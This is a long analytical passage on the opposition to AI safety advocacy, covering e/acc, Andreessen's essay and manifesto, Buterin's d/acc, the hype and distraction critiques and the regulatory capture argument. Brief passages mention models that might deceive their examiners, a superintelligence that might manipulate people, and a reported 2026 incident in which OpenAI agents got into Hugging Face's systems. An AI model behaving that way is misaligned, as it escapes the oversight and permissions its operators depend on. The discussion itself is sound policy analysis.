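The founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc) reacted to AI safety advocates' ideas and growing power. Sociologists of countermovements expect opposition when a movement shows signs of success, and Bankman-Fried's money was a sign that anyone in the industry could see. Advocates could not have hidden AI safety from e/acc by speaking only to insiders, because e/acc's founders were insiders too. Verdon mentioned parties where the two groups mixed happily.

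In the conversation, Andreessen described himself as an "un-ironic accelerationist". He argued from economics rather than thermodynamics, saying that economic progress had been too slow since the 1970s and that slow growth makes politics bitter. He then compared writers on AI safety to Lenin, who in his telling was a crank whose articles nobody read for 25 years, until a crisis and the German government brought him to power. He disliked the thought of intellectuals in San Francisco or Oxford planning the future of humanity, which he called "the communist impulse". He warned that the European Union might adopt their ideas and that the danger was "higher than people think".

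Andreessen made these remarks before Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* and before any senator had proposed a licence for AI developers. Andreessen, an investor who later became the opposition's best-known writer, already saw AI safety as a political threat.

In another Twitter Space that March, the musician Grimes told e/acc's founders that their rhetoric was "freaking people out" and would lead people to demand regulation.

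### "Why AI Will Save the World"

The public turn brought Andreessen into the open. Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on 6 June, a week after the extinction statement, answered it and the pause letter at length. In the passage about people who believe in killer AI, he linked to news of the pause letter, to news of Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and to Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, reports that he wrote the 7,000-word essay because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington", an explanation he gave on a podcast, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World*. Judging by the evidence from March, the publicity changed when and how loudly he spoke much more than what he thought. His mention of Washington suggests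 that he minded officials listening to the warnings more than he minded the public hearing them.

Andreessen begins the essay with AI's benefits. He argues that intelligence improves nearly everything in human life and that AI can add to it. Every child could have an "infinitely patient" tutor, and every scientist a collaborator. He then calls the fear of AI a moral panic like earlier ones over electric light and cars, though he grants that a panic may contain a legitimate concern. He divides those who want regulation into sincere "Baptists" and self-interested "bootleggers", borrowing an old model from economics of how reformers end up serving business.

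Andreessen's main argument about extinction is that fearing it from AI is a category error. He says evolution shaped animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. In his view, AI has no goals because it is not alive, and it will not come alive any more "than your toaster will".

The danger doesn't depend on whether AI is alive. A chess program isn't alive and in one sense wants nothing, but it will still take your queen. Advocates worry about a system that pursues an objective across many steps and treats human interference as an obstacle, regardless of what happens inside it. Andreessen says that people will control AI, but the dispute is about whether they can.

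Andreessen's second and better argument is that predictions of doom are unscientific because nobody can name a test that would refute them, or a sign that the danger is near. Some advocates did speak as if the burden of proof lay wholly on the other side. But parts of the worry can be tested, such as whether a model will deceive the people who examine it. The same objection also applies to Andreessen's own claim that technology "never will" destroy jobs on balance, since it has no date by which it could be proved wrong.

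Andreessen then says that AI risk has become a cult, and compares it to religious movements that await the end of the world. The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay with objections, thinks AI is very unlikely to kill everyone, but he points out that calling people cultists does not answer whether they are right. He also objects that Andreessen contradicts himself by describing AI as compassionate and loving when he discusses its benefits but as only code when he discusses its dangers.

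Andreessen treats four other risks, and the quality varies.

- *Harmful speech.* He expects any system for restricting what AI says to expand until governments and activists control it. He wrote from experience of social media, where such rules did grow.
- *Jobs.* He argues that there is no fixed amount of work to share out. Machines lower prices, people spend the savings on other things, and new jobs appear. Jacobs finds this the strongest part, though he adds that the new jobs may be worse than the old ones.
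- *Inequality.* Sellers get richer by reaching the whole world than by keeping a technology to themselves, so everyone will have AI.
- *Misuse.* He agrees that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile states. His remedy is to enforce existing laws and use AI for defence against cyberattacks and disease.

The final danger Andreessen describes, and in his view the greatest, is that China might lead the world in AI. He recommends that large and small companies build as fast as they can, that open-source developers face no regulatory barriers, and that government and industry work together on defence. Rivalry with China was therefore part of the case against regulation from the beginning.

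Within days, a partner at Point Nine, a European venture firm that invests in AI startups, replied to Andreessen in *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*. The partner accepted everything Andreessen had written about the benefits of AI but rejected his dismissal of the dangers.

### The manifesto and its enemies

Andreessen (2023) published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* four months later, on 16 October 2023. It is a creed of about 5,000 words, only a few of them about AI, and most paragraphs begin with "We believe". Andreessen's central argument is that lasting economic growth has to come from better technology, because the other sources of growth are more people and more natural resources, and populations are shrinking in rich countries while resources have limits. He argues that free markets are the best way to produce this growth, because the knowledge needed to run an economy is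 scattered among millions of people and no planner can collect it. This idea about knowledge comes from Friedrich Hayek, and it is much older and stronger than anything in the e/acc Notes. Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that inventors keep about 2 percent of the value they create and everyone else gets the rest.

The debt to e/acc is open all the same. Andreessen declares a belief in accelerationism, and puts @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord at the top of a list of "patron saints". He takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from the philosopher Nick Land, who saw capitalism as an alien intelligence with little use for people. Andreessen insists on the reverse: "The techno-capital machine works for us." On this he is a good deal more conventional than Verdon. Some of his other saints are surprising. Bertrand Russell spent his last decades campaigning against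 nuclear weapons because he feared that they would end the human race, and John von Neumann wrote an essay in 1955 called *Can We Survive Technology?*

Under the heading "The Enemy", Andreessen describes six decades of "mass demoralization" and lists its slogans: existential risk, sustainability, ESG (investment by environmental and social criteria), the Sustainable Development Goals, social responsibility, stakeholder capitalism, the precautionary principle, trust and safety, tech ethics, risk management, de-growth and the limits to growth. He says his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people.

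Andreessen's June essay was an answer to the advocates, but his October manifesto treated them as one enemy among many. Existential risk comes first on its list of twelve, but most of the other items had irritated businessmen long before anyone worried about language models. Andreessen could have written almost the same manifesto, with one item fewer, if the advocates had never gone public. The list therefore supports the third explanation of the opposition, a standing dislike of restraints on technology, better than anything else he wrote.

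In his most quoted lines, Andreessen argues that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire, so slowing it down will kill people. He calls those deaths "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) asked who was seriously proposing to slow down AI in science and medicine, and also raised the lives that AI might end. 404 Media likewise accused him of fighting a straw man. They have a point about the pause letter, which would have left existing medical tools alone. But the accusation isn't wholly right, because Yudkowsky proposed a ban with no end date, and a general system it prevented might have found a cure.

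Whether delaying AI would save lives overall depends on how much the delay would reduce the risk of human extinction. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, which is an unrealistic assumption, a one-year delay would mean 60 million people died who could have been saved. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points (60 million divided by 8 billion). If AI would prevent one million deaths a year, the threshold falls to about 0.0125 percentage points. Counting future generations, which these figures leave out, would favour caution further.

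Andreessen can reply that the risk of extinction is zero, or that a pause in America would leave China's risk-taking unchanged. In either case, delay would save nobody and still do all of its harm. This position is consistent, but the accusation of murder adds nothing to it, because the accusation persuades only readers who already agree that the danger is imaginary or that delay would not reduce it.

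### The author's money

Mother Jones reports that Andreessen's firm had invested in dozens of AI companies. He didn't hide this, and the June essay ends with a promise to back as many AI engineers as the firm can. A critic at Disconnect noted that the firm had also been among the loudest promoters of cryptocurrency, and suggested that AI had arrived just in time to replace crypto after the crash.

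A financial interest doesn't make an argument wrong. But Andreessen is poorly placed to say so, because he wrote that anyone who earns a salary or receives grants for spreading alarm about AI is "probably a Bootlegger". Jacobs applied the same test to him, noting that the more AI succeeds, the more he earns. Andreessen's recommendations also suit an investor in young companies very well. He asks for freedom to build, no rules for open-source software, which many startups rely on, and no legal protection for the largest firms.

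When the manifesto appeared, Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) described Andreessen as someone Senator Chuck Schumer listened to and as a star guest at Schumer's next AI forum on 24 October. AI safety advocates and their opponents were now speaking to Schumer within weeks of each other.

### Buterin's alternative

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published a 10,000-word essay called *My techno-optimism* in late November 2023. Fortune (2023) covered it as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology and his fear of concentrated power, but disagrees with him about AI. He thinks AI differs from earlier inventions because it could become smarter than people and displace them.

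He called his position d/acc, where the *d* stands for defensive, and also for decentralised or differential. He argued that some technologies make it easier to attack and others make it easier to defend, and that people should speed up the defensive ones. Vaccines, clean indoor air, secure software and tools for checking whether information is true all protect people without giving anyone much power over others. A society with plenty of these could survive more accidents and deliberate harm, and would have less need of a world government to prevent them. He complained, in a remark quoted by Unchained, that both camps had too many plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

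Andreessen had also recommended defensive uses of AI, so he and Buterin agree on more than their quarrel suggests. But Buterin doesn't assume defence will keep up by itself. He would choose what to accelerate, and was prepared to consider slowing the most dangerous systems if defence fell behind.

The d/acc approach has two main difficulties. First, many technologies can serve both defence and attack, since a tool that helps design vaccines may also help design a virus. Second, defence has usually improved after a disaster. People dealt with smog and acid rain after suffering from them for years, but AI safety advocates fear a failure that leaves nobody to learn from it. The approach is more convincing as a response to misuse by people than as a response to a machine that escapes control.

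Buterin's essay was one of the few pieces well received on both sides. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, praised it for combining ideas that people usually treat as opposed. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, counted it among his favourite essays and interviewed Buterin at length. The startup investor Entrepreneur First set up a programme called def/acc. Buterin took extinction seriously in public without making enemies of people who build things, which suggests some technologists objected less to the warning than to the remedies that usually came with it.

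### The OpenAI crisis and the unmasking

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Two of the directors who had voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and both lost their seats.

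OpenAI's board did not give AI risk as its reason for firing Sam Altman, and people involved still disagree about how much it mattered. Accelerationists nevertheless blamed a few effective altruists for nearly destroying the most successful AI company in the world. Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, dates e/acc's entry into the mainstream to this episode. It gave the movement a villain and a victim whom everyone in the industry knew. The danger from a cautious board was also now concrete, because many OpenAI employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion.

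The crisis complicates the case for keeping AI safety advocacy quiet. The directors held power through an unusual arrangement in which a nonprofit board controlled the company, and seats on such boards were the kind of discreet influence that quiet persuasion was meant to secure. They hadn't published an open letter or frightened anybody on television. Yet when they used their power, with little explanation, they gave e/acc one of its best recruiting moments. A defender of quiet advocacy could fairly answer that a year of public warnings had prepared people to see the dismissal as an extremist plot, and both accounts may be true.

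Two weeks later, Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon by comparing recordings of his voice. He had about 67,100 followers at the time, according to Studio Dirt. Even some of his fiercest opponents thought Forbes should not have revealed his name. Verdon used the attention to introduce his startup, Extropic, which designs computing hardware for AI. He too now had a commercial interest in acceleration, although he had argued for it before he had a product to sell. He began appearing on podcasts under his own name. In *Ep 76* of the investor Joe Lonsdale's podcast, Lonsdale presented e/acc as a cultural counterforce to "degrowth and doomer movements".

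By then the label had spread well beyond its founders' circle. The New Atlantis names Garry Tan, president of the startup school Y Combinator, and several other executives as sympathisers. Asparouhova points out that many of the technologists e/acc attracted don't work on AI, and she sees the movement as a response to public distrust of the whole industry as well as to AI safety. Technology workers had been criticised for years over social media, political strife and rents in San Francisco, and e/acc's message was that they could be proud of their work again. If she is right, opposition to AI safety was only part of its appeal to later recruits.

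### Where the movement stands in 2026

It is difficult to measure e/acc in 2026 because nobody keeps a membership list. It never became an organisation with staff, a budget or a legislative programme. Mark Pincus, founder of the games company Zynga, still used the name when he welcomed Donald Trump's election victory in November 2024, and critics were still attacking e/acc in 2025.

The ideas have lasted better than the joke. On 1 January 2026, Andreessen's firm republished Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), a conversation between its two founders about the manifesto, apparently seeing no need to update it. The thermodynamic argument has mostly disappeared, leaving Andreessen's more familiar case that growth is good, that regulation protects incumbents, and that America must beat China. His firm has since backed that case with lobbyists and campaign money.

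## The claim that extinction warnings are industry hype

Marc Andreessen feared that officials would believe the extinction warnings and stifle the AI industry. Other critics, mostly academics who study the harm AI systems already do, want companies under tighter control. They worried that officials who believed the warnings would be too lenient with the industry.

Critics who call the warnings hype make three claims, which people often treat as one. The first is that the warnings advertise AI, because a machine that could end civilisation must be very powerful. The second is that they distract the public and governments from harms that are happening now. The third is that they are insincere, because the executives who issue them don't believe them. Each claim needs its own evidence, since a warning can help to sell software even if it is sincere, and can be insincere without distracting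 anyone.

### Warnings as advertising

The idea that critics can do a company's marketing for it predates the pause letter. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science and technology studies at Virginia Tech, named it "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, meaning criticism that relies on and adds to the hype about the technology it attacks. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* later brought the word to a wider audience.

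Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, gives an example about emotion-recognition software rather than extinction. In 2021 Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments would use the software to pick dissidents out of a crowd with great accuracy. Sharma thinks it can't read emotions at all. A legislator who shared Merkley's fear might ban it at protests but allow it in job interviews, where it would keep rejecting people for no good reason. The ban would also support the manufacturers' claim that the product works.

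The example depends on the software being useless. If it were accurate, Merkley's fear would be reasonable. So critics have to show that AI is weaker than the warnings suppose before they can dismiss those warnings as "criti-hype."

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, criticized the pause letter when it came out in March 2023. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil, they objected that the letter relied on OpenAI's own paper for the claim that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks. They argued that exams designed for humans are a poor measure of how useful a language model is. They answered each of the letter's fears with something that had already happened. In response to the warning about floods of propaganda, they cited the news site CNET, which found errors in 41 of 77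 financial articles drafted by an automated tool. In response to the question of whether machines should take every job, they cited workers who earned less than $2 an hour for filtering toxic material out of ChatGPT. They also noted that fear of misuse gives companies an excuse for secrecy, one OpenAI had used to explain why it revealed so little about GPT-4.

The letter had cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known 2021 paper on the harms of language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote the paper, responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds makes people trust chatbots too much and shifts the blame for what a system does from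 its builders to the machine. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's narrative benefited the supporters of the institute that published it.

The most elaborate version of the advertising claim appeared in November 2026, in Luccioni and LaCroix's *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*. It starts from the sociologist Stanley Cohen's account of a moral panic, in which newspapers exaggerate a small incident, respectable people condemn a group of outsiders, and governments bring in controls that outlast the panic. Luccioni and LaCroix think the AI panic is inverted, because the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind spread alarm about their own products. They argue that a company that says its technology could destroy civilisation is telling investors that the technology is immensely powerful,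 and can then ask for more money to build a safer version. Protesters unintentionally help, they argue, because slogans against "AI" as if it were one creature confirm the companies' picture of it.

Luccioni and LaCroix give a plausible account of how alarm could be profitable, but they don't measure whether it is. One of the headlines they cite as examples of alarm is about an Anthropic filing that mentions existential risks. American companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose serious risks to investors, and their lawyers write those passages mainly to prevent lawsuits. Luccioni and LaCroix also leave out much of the movement. MIRI, for example, sells no AI and wants the whole industry to stop, so it is hard to see its warnings as promotion.

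Some AI executives have also discouraged the focus on extinction, which would mean giving up free publicity if fear helped sell AI. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wanted people to concentrate on current problems and doubted the futuristic predictions. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the attention to extinction at the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023.

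Still, fear of AI has sometimes contributed to its development. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, for example, helped motivate OpenAI's founders. The warnings probably attracted some money and talent, especially early on, but this doesn't show that companies invented them for that purpose.

### Critics who want more rules

Most of these critics work in AI ethics. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces much of their quarrel with AI safety researchers to one factual disagreement. Safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build machines they can't control, while ethics researchers think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Anyone who thinks the chance is negligible will naturally suspect the motives of people who keep talking about it.

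The two camps also have different moral priorities, and both hold grudges. Ethics researchers tend to put people who are already badly off first, while safety researchers tend to count everyone equally, including people not yet born. Gebru and Mitchell both lost their jobs at Google after a dispute over *Stochastic Parrots*, and ethics researchers resent that companies that punished their colleagues fund work on extinction. Safety researchers complain that their critics prefer insults to arguments, for instance by calling language models "spicy autocorrect".

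Bristow and colleagues found that the camps nevertheless support many of the same policies. Gebru and her co-authors want laws that make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate. Narayanan and Kapoor want product-safety and consumer-protection rules, and have suggested taxing AI companies to fund the arts. Luccioni and LaCroix want governments to enforce existing laws on negligence, copyright and competition, and to write new ones for particular uses of AI. Effective accelerationists would oppose nearly all of these policies.

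A general dislike of regulation therefore can't explain why ethics researchers oppose the extinction warning. Publicity explains some of their opposition. Gebru, Bender and their colleagues responded within days to a public letter that had used their work, and no bill threatened their income. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) published their objections in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* on the same day as the extinction statement, arguing that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. But the letters mostly let these critics say what they already thought, and the advocates' quieter work had annoyed them before then because it competed for money and recruits.

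### The distraction argument, step by step

The claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms mostly appeared in newspapers, blogs and interviews, where nobody has to state premises. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt it as a formal argument:

1. Discussion of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment. It lets technology executives dominate debate about policy while they argue for self-regulation. AI companies use it to turn public discussion towards future risks. And political leaders concentrate their proposals on AI that doesn't exist yet.
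2. If the discussion has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of AI today.
3. So it does distract from them.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but Swoboda and colleagues reject most of them. Risto Uuk, one of the co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so their judgement deserves the same scrutiny as a company researcher's.

On *hype and investment*, they note that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. They think ChatGPT caused both the investment and the anxiety. That is surely right about most of the money, but they go too far in saying there is no evidence that the anxiety had any effect on investment, since OpenAI was founded partly out of concern about AI risk.

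The critics have a better case about executives. Nature quoted one critic who thought that letters by industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives have dominated policy in many industries, including tobacco and energy, where they usually played down risks. On this view, executives' influence comes from wealth and would continue even if nobody mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that many signatories of the extinction statement had no company to protect.

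The evidence about companies' public statements is mixed. When Google's Gemini produced historically absurd pictures in February 2024, Google's chief executive responded promptly to the embarrassment, calling the results unacceptable and taking the feature offline. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements stopped employees from reporting safety risks to regulators. Swoboda and colleagues take this as a sign that OpenAI wanted less talk of danger. But a company could be happy to issue vague warnings itself and still want to silence an employee who has a specific one.

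The claim that extinction warnings distract politicians from current problems is the weakest. In 2024, Governor Newsom signed several California bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed the one on catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

The second premise depends on attention being limited, so that more for one danger means less for another. Suppose that present harms get all the attention paid to AI's dangers, and that extinction then enters the news and takes a share *s* of a larger total. Present harms get more attention than before if the total has grown by a factor of more than 1/(1 − *s*). If extinction takes a quarter of the attention, for example, the total has to grow by a third for present harms to get as much as before. Interest in AI grew enormously after 2022, but ChatGPT would have caused much of that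 growth without the warnings, and only the growth that the warnings added counts in their favour.

Extinction warnings are more likely to distract from present harms where money or time is limited. Newspapers can print more articles about AI, but a foundation with a fixed budget or a legislature in the last week of its session has to choose. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some such trade-offs exist. For example, removing racist text from training data may do very little to keep a more capable system under control. The critics' case is strongest for grants and committee hours, so anyone who wants to show that the warnings did harm would do best to look there.

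### An experiment on distraction

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested whether the warnings distract ordinary readers from AI's immediate harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions, all about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to a control group that read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in content more than in tone.

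Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group.

| What participants rated | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 † | not asked | +0.25 † |
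| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 † | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

† Statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

The headlines about extinction made people somewhat more worried about it. They didn't reliably make people less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, and in the first study they made people slightly more worried about these harms. Every group in the third study rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

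The figure of −0.42 is the project's best evidence for distraction. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction (*p* = 0.051), but that alone is no reason to ignore it. However, the larger third study found a small rise on the same question. Its published result implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as big as the earlier one looks unlikely.

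The experiments have important limits. Five headlines are little exposure compared with three years of news, and participants answered immediately, so nobody knows how long the effects last. The samples were balanced by ideology and gender but came from a website that pays people to take surveys. The control group read no headlines, which makes it hard to separate the effect of reading about extinction from the effect of reading about AI. Participants could also rate every danger highly, while a senator's staff has limited time to divide among them. Hoes and Gilardi have good evidence that frightening headlines don't crowd out readers' other worries, but Nature's editorial was mostly about governments and executives.

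### Do they mean it?

The charge of insincerity usually concerns company executives. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender called corporate talk of existential risk "posturing" and a "maneuver". At a conference in June 2023, Gebru questioned the credibility of people who had gone from praising AI to warning about it while investing in AI companies. In a tweet that Techdirt quoted, Narayanan called the long-term concerns "valid" but said that people had "strategically deployed" them to divert attention.

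Gebru has also made an argument that is hard to reconcile with the charge of hype, because it treats people who warn of extinction as believers. In 2023 she and the philosopher Émile Torres coined TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces their paper, which the journal *First Monday* published in April 2024, as an explanation of why so many people want to build artificial general intelligence. Gebru and Torres argue that the seven movements overlap, share founders, and descend from twentieth-century eugenics. They place both accelerationists and doomers in the bundle, as rival believers in a coming utopia or apocalypse.

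If executives hold these ideas, however, they are probably sincere, even if misguided, when they say AI might kill everyone. A critic can consistently call some people fanatics and others cynics, but has to say who belongs in each group.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the TESCREAL label is informative, and some of the people it covers have little in common. Many effective altruists work on malaria and have no interest in living forever. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. Even a proven link to eugenics wouldn't settle whether AI is dangerous, because an idea with disreputable origins can still be true. Gebru and Torres's description of the founders' social world is better supported, since many of the founders did read the same books and go to the same parties.

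Sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than statements. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He was 75 and already famous, so he gave up less than a younger man would have, but it is hard to see what commercial interest he had in giving the warnings.

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising it, even though he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it wouldn't take back former employees' vested shares, and he kept his.

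The chief executives who signed the extinction statement kept their jobs and went on building AI. Their conduct is consistent with hypocrisy, but also with a sincere belief that a more reckless rival would build the technology anyway. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He can't have invented the worry to sell ChatGPT, though he may have found it useful later. What he believes now is unclear from the public record.

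Sincere warnings also do not rule out self-interest in policy, since an executive may fear extinction and still prefer rules that would shut out smaller rivals.

### Science fiction after 2026

In 2023 critics could describe the extinction warning as science fiction because chatbots were obviously limited. Hanna and Bender compared them to Magic 8 Balls, toys that answer any question with a stock phrase, and denied that they could reason. They also dismissed OpenAI's claim that its models could solve problems they hadn't seen in training, because outsiders couldn't check the training data.

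Part of this charge is now wrong. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. The model couldn't have copied the answer, because nobody had found one. People may still argue over whether to call this reasoning, but that argument no longer has much to do with what AI can accomplish.

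Narayanan and Kapoor had already moved to a more defensible position in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity (Berkman Klein Center, 2025) and accept that its effects will be large. But they expect those effects to arrive slowly, because firms, laws and habits have to change before people can use a new invention, and because institutions are cautious where mistakes are dangerous. They also predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events.

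*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, lists their predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that events had refuted or soon would. This was a little premature for forecasting. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compared the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which was not statistically significant, down from 20 points in spring 2025. The prediction has held so far, but it may not hold for much longer.

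An AI system may be brilliant at geometry and have no tendency to resist its owners, so better AI doesn't by itself prove that the extinction warning is right. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* (2023) that even a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips, so it would have reason to keep us alive until machines could run the whole economy. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence might get what it needed by trading on markets or manipulating people. Neither side can test this yet. The title of *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to Nature's editorial, sums up the usual response to such uncertainty, which is that the bigger the possible disaster, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

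Some of the evidence now comes from real incidents. In July 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Safety advocates would call that a small loss of control. Luccioni and LaCroix call it a failure of corporate security, and object that talk of "rogue" agents lets OpenAI escape ordinary negligence law. Both descriptions can be correct, since a court could hold a company liable for failing to control what it built.

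## The claim that AI safety advocacy serves regulatory capture

Critics who think AI companies exaggerate the danger of extinction suggest motives such as free advertising and regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules to its own advantage. According to the regulatory capture argument, frightened legislators will write safety rules so expensive to follow that only the largest AI companies can obey them, and smaller rivals will give up. Investors in small companies make this accusation most often, but some academics who want stricter regulation make it too.

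### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist George Stigler set out the classic theory of regulatory capture in 1971. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes his conclusion that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. This is puzzling because voters rarely want to protect rich companies from competition.

Bruce Yandle explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) how such rules can pass anyway. Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, had taken another government job in 1976 hoping to teach regulators some economics. He found that many of them already knew it, and that companies didn't always oppose costly rules. Some companies were afraid he would get rid of the rules.

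His example is a law that closes bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for it because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, want it because bars compete with them. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, the bootleggers get more customers, and the regulators are content because a simple law is easy to administer. The two groups never need to meet, and the Baptists may not know that the bootleggers profit from their campaign.

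Marc Andreessen applied the model to AI in his June 2023 essay, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, likewise casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. In this analogy, the large AI companies are the bootleggers. Suppose a licence costs every developer $5 million a year in lawyers, tests and audits. That is 0.05 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and half for a startup that takes in $10 million. The large company benefits overall if having fewer competitors is worth more than $5 million a year to it.

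This accusation is harder to refute than the charge of insincerity, since it could be true even if every advocate is honest. But it doesn't show that the advocates are wrong. Yandle's theory, which he called "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, explains who supports a rule, and the Baptists may still be right about drink. A bootlegger wants the bars closed but needs people to keep drinking. A large AI company might likewise profit from a licence, but it would lose its business in the worldwide halt that MIRI wants, so the model fits advocates of licensing much better than advocates of a halt.

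### From Altman's licence to the attack on Anthropic

The charge took hold after a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what they would do about AI if they were "queen or king for a day". According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted a new agency to issue and revoke licences for any AI project above a certain level of capability, tests for dangerous abilities such as copying itself onto other computers, and independent audits. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

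Altman anticipated the objection. He told Senator Peter Welch that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and that Congress shouldn't impose a burden that his company could handle but a smaller one couldn't. The next witness, the AI researcher Gary Marcus, also warned of "regulatory capture", meaning rules that achieve nothing except to keep out small companies. Marcus also favoured a new agency, so the first prominent warning about capture came from someone who agreed with much of Altman's proposal.

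Another of Altman's answers offers more support for the suspicion of regulatory capture. When Senator Cory Booker asked whether it was dangerous for so few companies to control the most advanced models, Altman saw benefits as well as dangers, because there would be fewer developers to watch closely. This is true, but a market leader would also have an interest in Congress believing it.

Business Insider reports that in October 2023 Andrew Ng accused the largest technology companies of spreading the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct" because they wanted strict rules that would shut out competitors. This goes further than Yandle, whose bootleggers only take advantage of moral arguments made by others, because Ng accused the companies of making the arguments themselves. Ng co-founded the research team Google Brain and had taught Altman at Stanford. He also runs a fund that starts AI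 companies, so he had an interest of his own.

Altman had changed his position by May 2025, when he returned to the Senate and urged Congress to keep doing what had worked and "not make a silly mistake". Fortune called this testimony "worlds away" from his appearance two years earlier. He stopped pressing for the licence just as his rivals were multiplying, which counts against the claim that he meant it to shut them out. A critic could reply that an administration that didn't want to regulate AI at all suited him better than a licence.

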